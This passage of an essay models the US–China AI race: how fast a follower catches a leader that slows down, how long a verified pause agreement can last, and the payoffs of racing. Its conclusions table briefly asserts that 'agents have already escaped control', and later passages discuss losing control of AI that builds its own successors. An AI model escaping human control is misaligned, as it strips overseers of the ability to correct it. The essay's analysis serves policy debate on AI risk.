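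The remaining worry is that the United States might slow down too much and accidentally let China pull ahead. If extra compute still made American research 1.9 times as fast as China's, an American lab could make up a three-month deficit in a little over three months. But if the research loop were strong by then, China's better models would speed up China's research. Slowing too much would therefore be more damaging the more strongly leads reinforce themselves.

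### How long a leader can wait

Gan describes the follower's progress with an equation that includes both research and catch-up:

follower's monthly progress = own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

where *δ* is the share of the gap that borrowed knowledge closes each month. When the leader slows down, the follower soon has less to borrow and slows down too. Lifland and colleagues make the same point about China, whose companies would have weaker American models to distill and less valuable secrets to steal.

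If the leader keeps a steady speed, the gap eventually settles where the two sides advance equally fast:

long-run gap = (leader's speed − follower's own research speed) ÷ *δ*

In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that stops. If the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, *δ* must be about 13 percent and the follower's research must be about 20 percent as fast as the leader's. A leader that slowed down without stopping would keep more of its lead.

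| Leader's speed compared with today | Long-run capability gap | Long-run time lag |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 2.3 times today's | 6.8 months |
| Unchanged | Same as today's | 6 months |
| Half as fast | 37% of today's | 4.5 months |
| Same as the follower's own research | Shrinks toward zero | Shrinks toward zero |

Doubling its pace extends the leader's lead by less than a month, and halving it shortens the lead by only a month and a half. The capability gap changes much more. A government that measures its lead in months would therefore think it loses little by slowing down, but one that cares about how much better its systems are on a given day would think it loses a lot.

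This is also a problem for Parrack's suggestion that the United States could spend twice as much on research as China and still increase its lead. Twice the compute makes research only about 1.4 times as fast. With the values used here, the capability gap would shrink to about a tenth of its present size, because China would also borrow American ideas. Better security would reduce *δ*, and halving *δ* would double the long-run gap.

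In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, the leader spends 50 percent of its compute on research at full speed, but 0.85 percent is enough to keep it ahead until it finishes. At 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The leader needs so little because Gan assumes the follower's research would be only 13 percent as fast as the leader's even if their models were equally good. If the leader stopped, a follower with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

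Staying slightly ahead isn't necessarily safe. In the model, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. Two rules make the leader's AI safer but raise the combined risk, one to 87 percent and the other to 97 percent. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and the follower catches up having done less safety research. The percentages are only illustrative, but the result is a good reason to slow down early rather than late.

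### How long an agreement can last

If both countries stopped, the gap between them would stay the same. But they would keep installing chips, so a country that secretly restarted would make faster progress the longer the pause had lasted. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a follower that secretly restarted after one year would need only 8.6 months to catch the paused leader, instead of 12, and one that restarted after two years would need 5.7.

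Inspectors must therefore find cheating sooner as time passes. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if they race. A country caught cheating ends up in a race. Cheating stops paying once the chance of detection reaches 32 percent, since

0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5

A 32 percent chance of detection is a low standard, since a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. As the time available shrinks, reaching even that level takes more inspections, which eventually cost more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends the limit to 31.8 months, and requiring both countries to do the same safety research extends it to 25.5 months.

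### Is being first worth so much?

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump, who posted that week about winning the AI race. Dan Wang, writing for Freedom Frequency, puts the American lead in models at six to nine months and wants Americans to overcome their fears of AI so they can pull further ahead. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says the main task is to avoid squandering the advantage democracies already have.

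In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei would need to specify which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and explain how a slightly better model would result in military domination. Manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics would presumably still matter.

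This criticism is fair. Followers have stayed within months of the leaders since R1, and nobody has shown that a lead of a few months gives a country lasting power. But AI did much less of the research during that period, so leads may behave differently when AI does nearly all of it.

Another argument for speed doesn't depend on China. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain, safety research may need advanced models, both to study and to help with the work. Slowing AI would then slow safety research too. Amodei answers that current models already give researchers far more to learn than they have had time for.

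### Four conclusions and what they assume

| Conclusion | What it assumes about leads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Race | A small lead soon becomes lasting, and the winner can control its AI | Followers have kept up so far, and agents have already escaped control |
| Slow down alone | The leader has time to spare or can regain what it loses | Export controls could fail, or the follower could draw level at the most dangerous stage |
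| Seek an agreement | Each side would detect cheating before it produced a decisive lead | Similar rivals have little time to respond |
| Put adoption first | Leads in models fade, or the second-best model is good enough | The research loop could leave followers too far behind |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs an end point, which for AI would be a level of capability that gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage. If no such level exists, better AI is still valuable, but falling behind is much less frightening because the loser can catch up. Competition over AI would then resemble competition over economic growth, which no country expects to end.

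Slowing frontier development fits well with putting adoption first. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the race into compute, models and applications, and the proposals would slow only the development of models. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company cuts the share of its compute used for research on better models from 64 to 19 percent, and the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent.

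Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree partly about how much time safety requires. A lead of 6 to 12 months might provide much of the year or two that Amodei wants. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so no plausible American lead would be enough without China's cooperation. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research only as fast as needed to avoid losing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. But he considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

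Governments can act before settling all of this. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) describes a RAND paper that advises the United States to keep its options open, for example by learning to track compute abroad and building technology to verify agreements.

### Why a self-reinforcing lead also favors an early agreement

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to explain why countries might race. In each pair of numbers, the first is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

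| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. If leads reinforce themselves, winning is worth more than 4 and losing is worse than 0, because the result is permanent. That makes racing more tempting, but it makes an agreement more valuable to any country that isn't sure of winning. The risk of an attack by a desperate follower gives the leader another reason to want an agreement.

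An agreement gets harder to reach as the likely winner becomes clearer. Gan's limit of 18.9 months assumes that each country would expect to hold half of the control over the future after a race. If the leader expected 55 percent, the agreement could last only 10.8 months, and at 60 percent only 2.9, because the follower would gain less by complying. A self-reinforcing lead would keep raising the leader's share, so if the countries waited a year to negotiate, there could be no agreement that both would accept. In RAND's simulations, weak early action similarly worked better than strong late action when technology reinforced itself.

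The danger of losing control of AI changes the payoffs. Suppose racing carries a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both countries with nothing. Racing while B holds back is then worth 2.8 to A on average, less than the 3 it gets by holding back too. With these numbers, A does better to hold back when B does once the risk exceeds 25 percent, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the numbers to matter. If A were certain that B would race, it would still race too, unless a second racer added so much danger that losing was the better option. So each country would need to convince the other that it was holding back, which is the purpose of inspections and embedded evaluators.

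Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make armies and factories irrelevant. Amodei partly agrees, saying it would be dangerous for any company to let AI build its own successors without human understanding. That fully automated research loop is also the most likely way for a short lead to become permanent, but a leader that can't control the resulting AI gains nothing by building it first.
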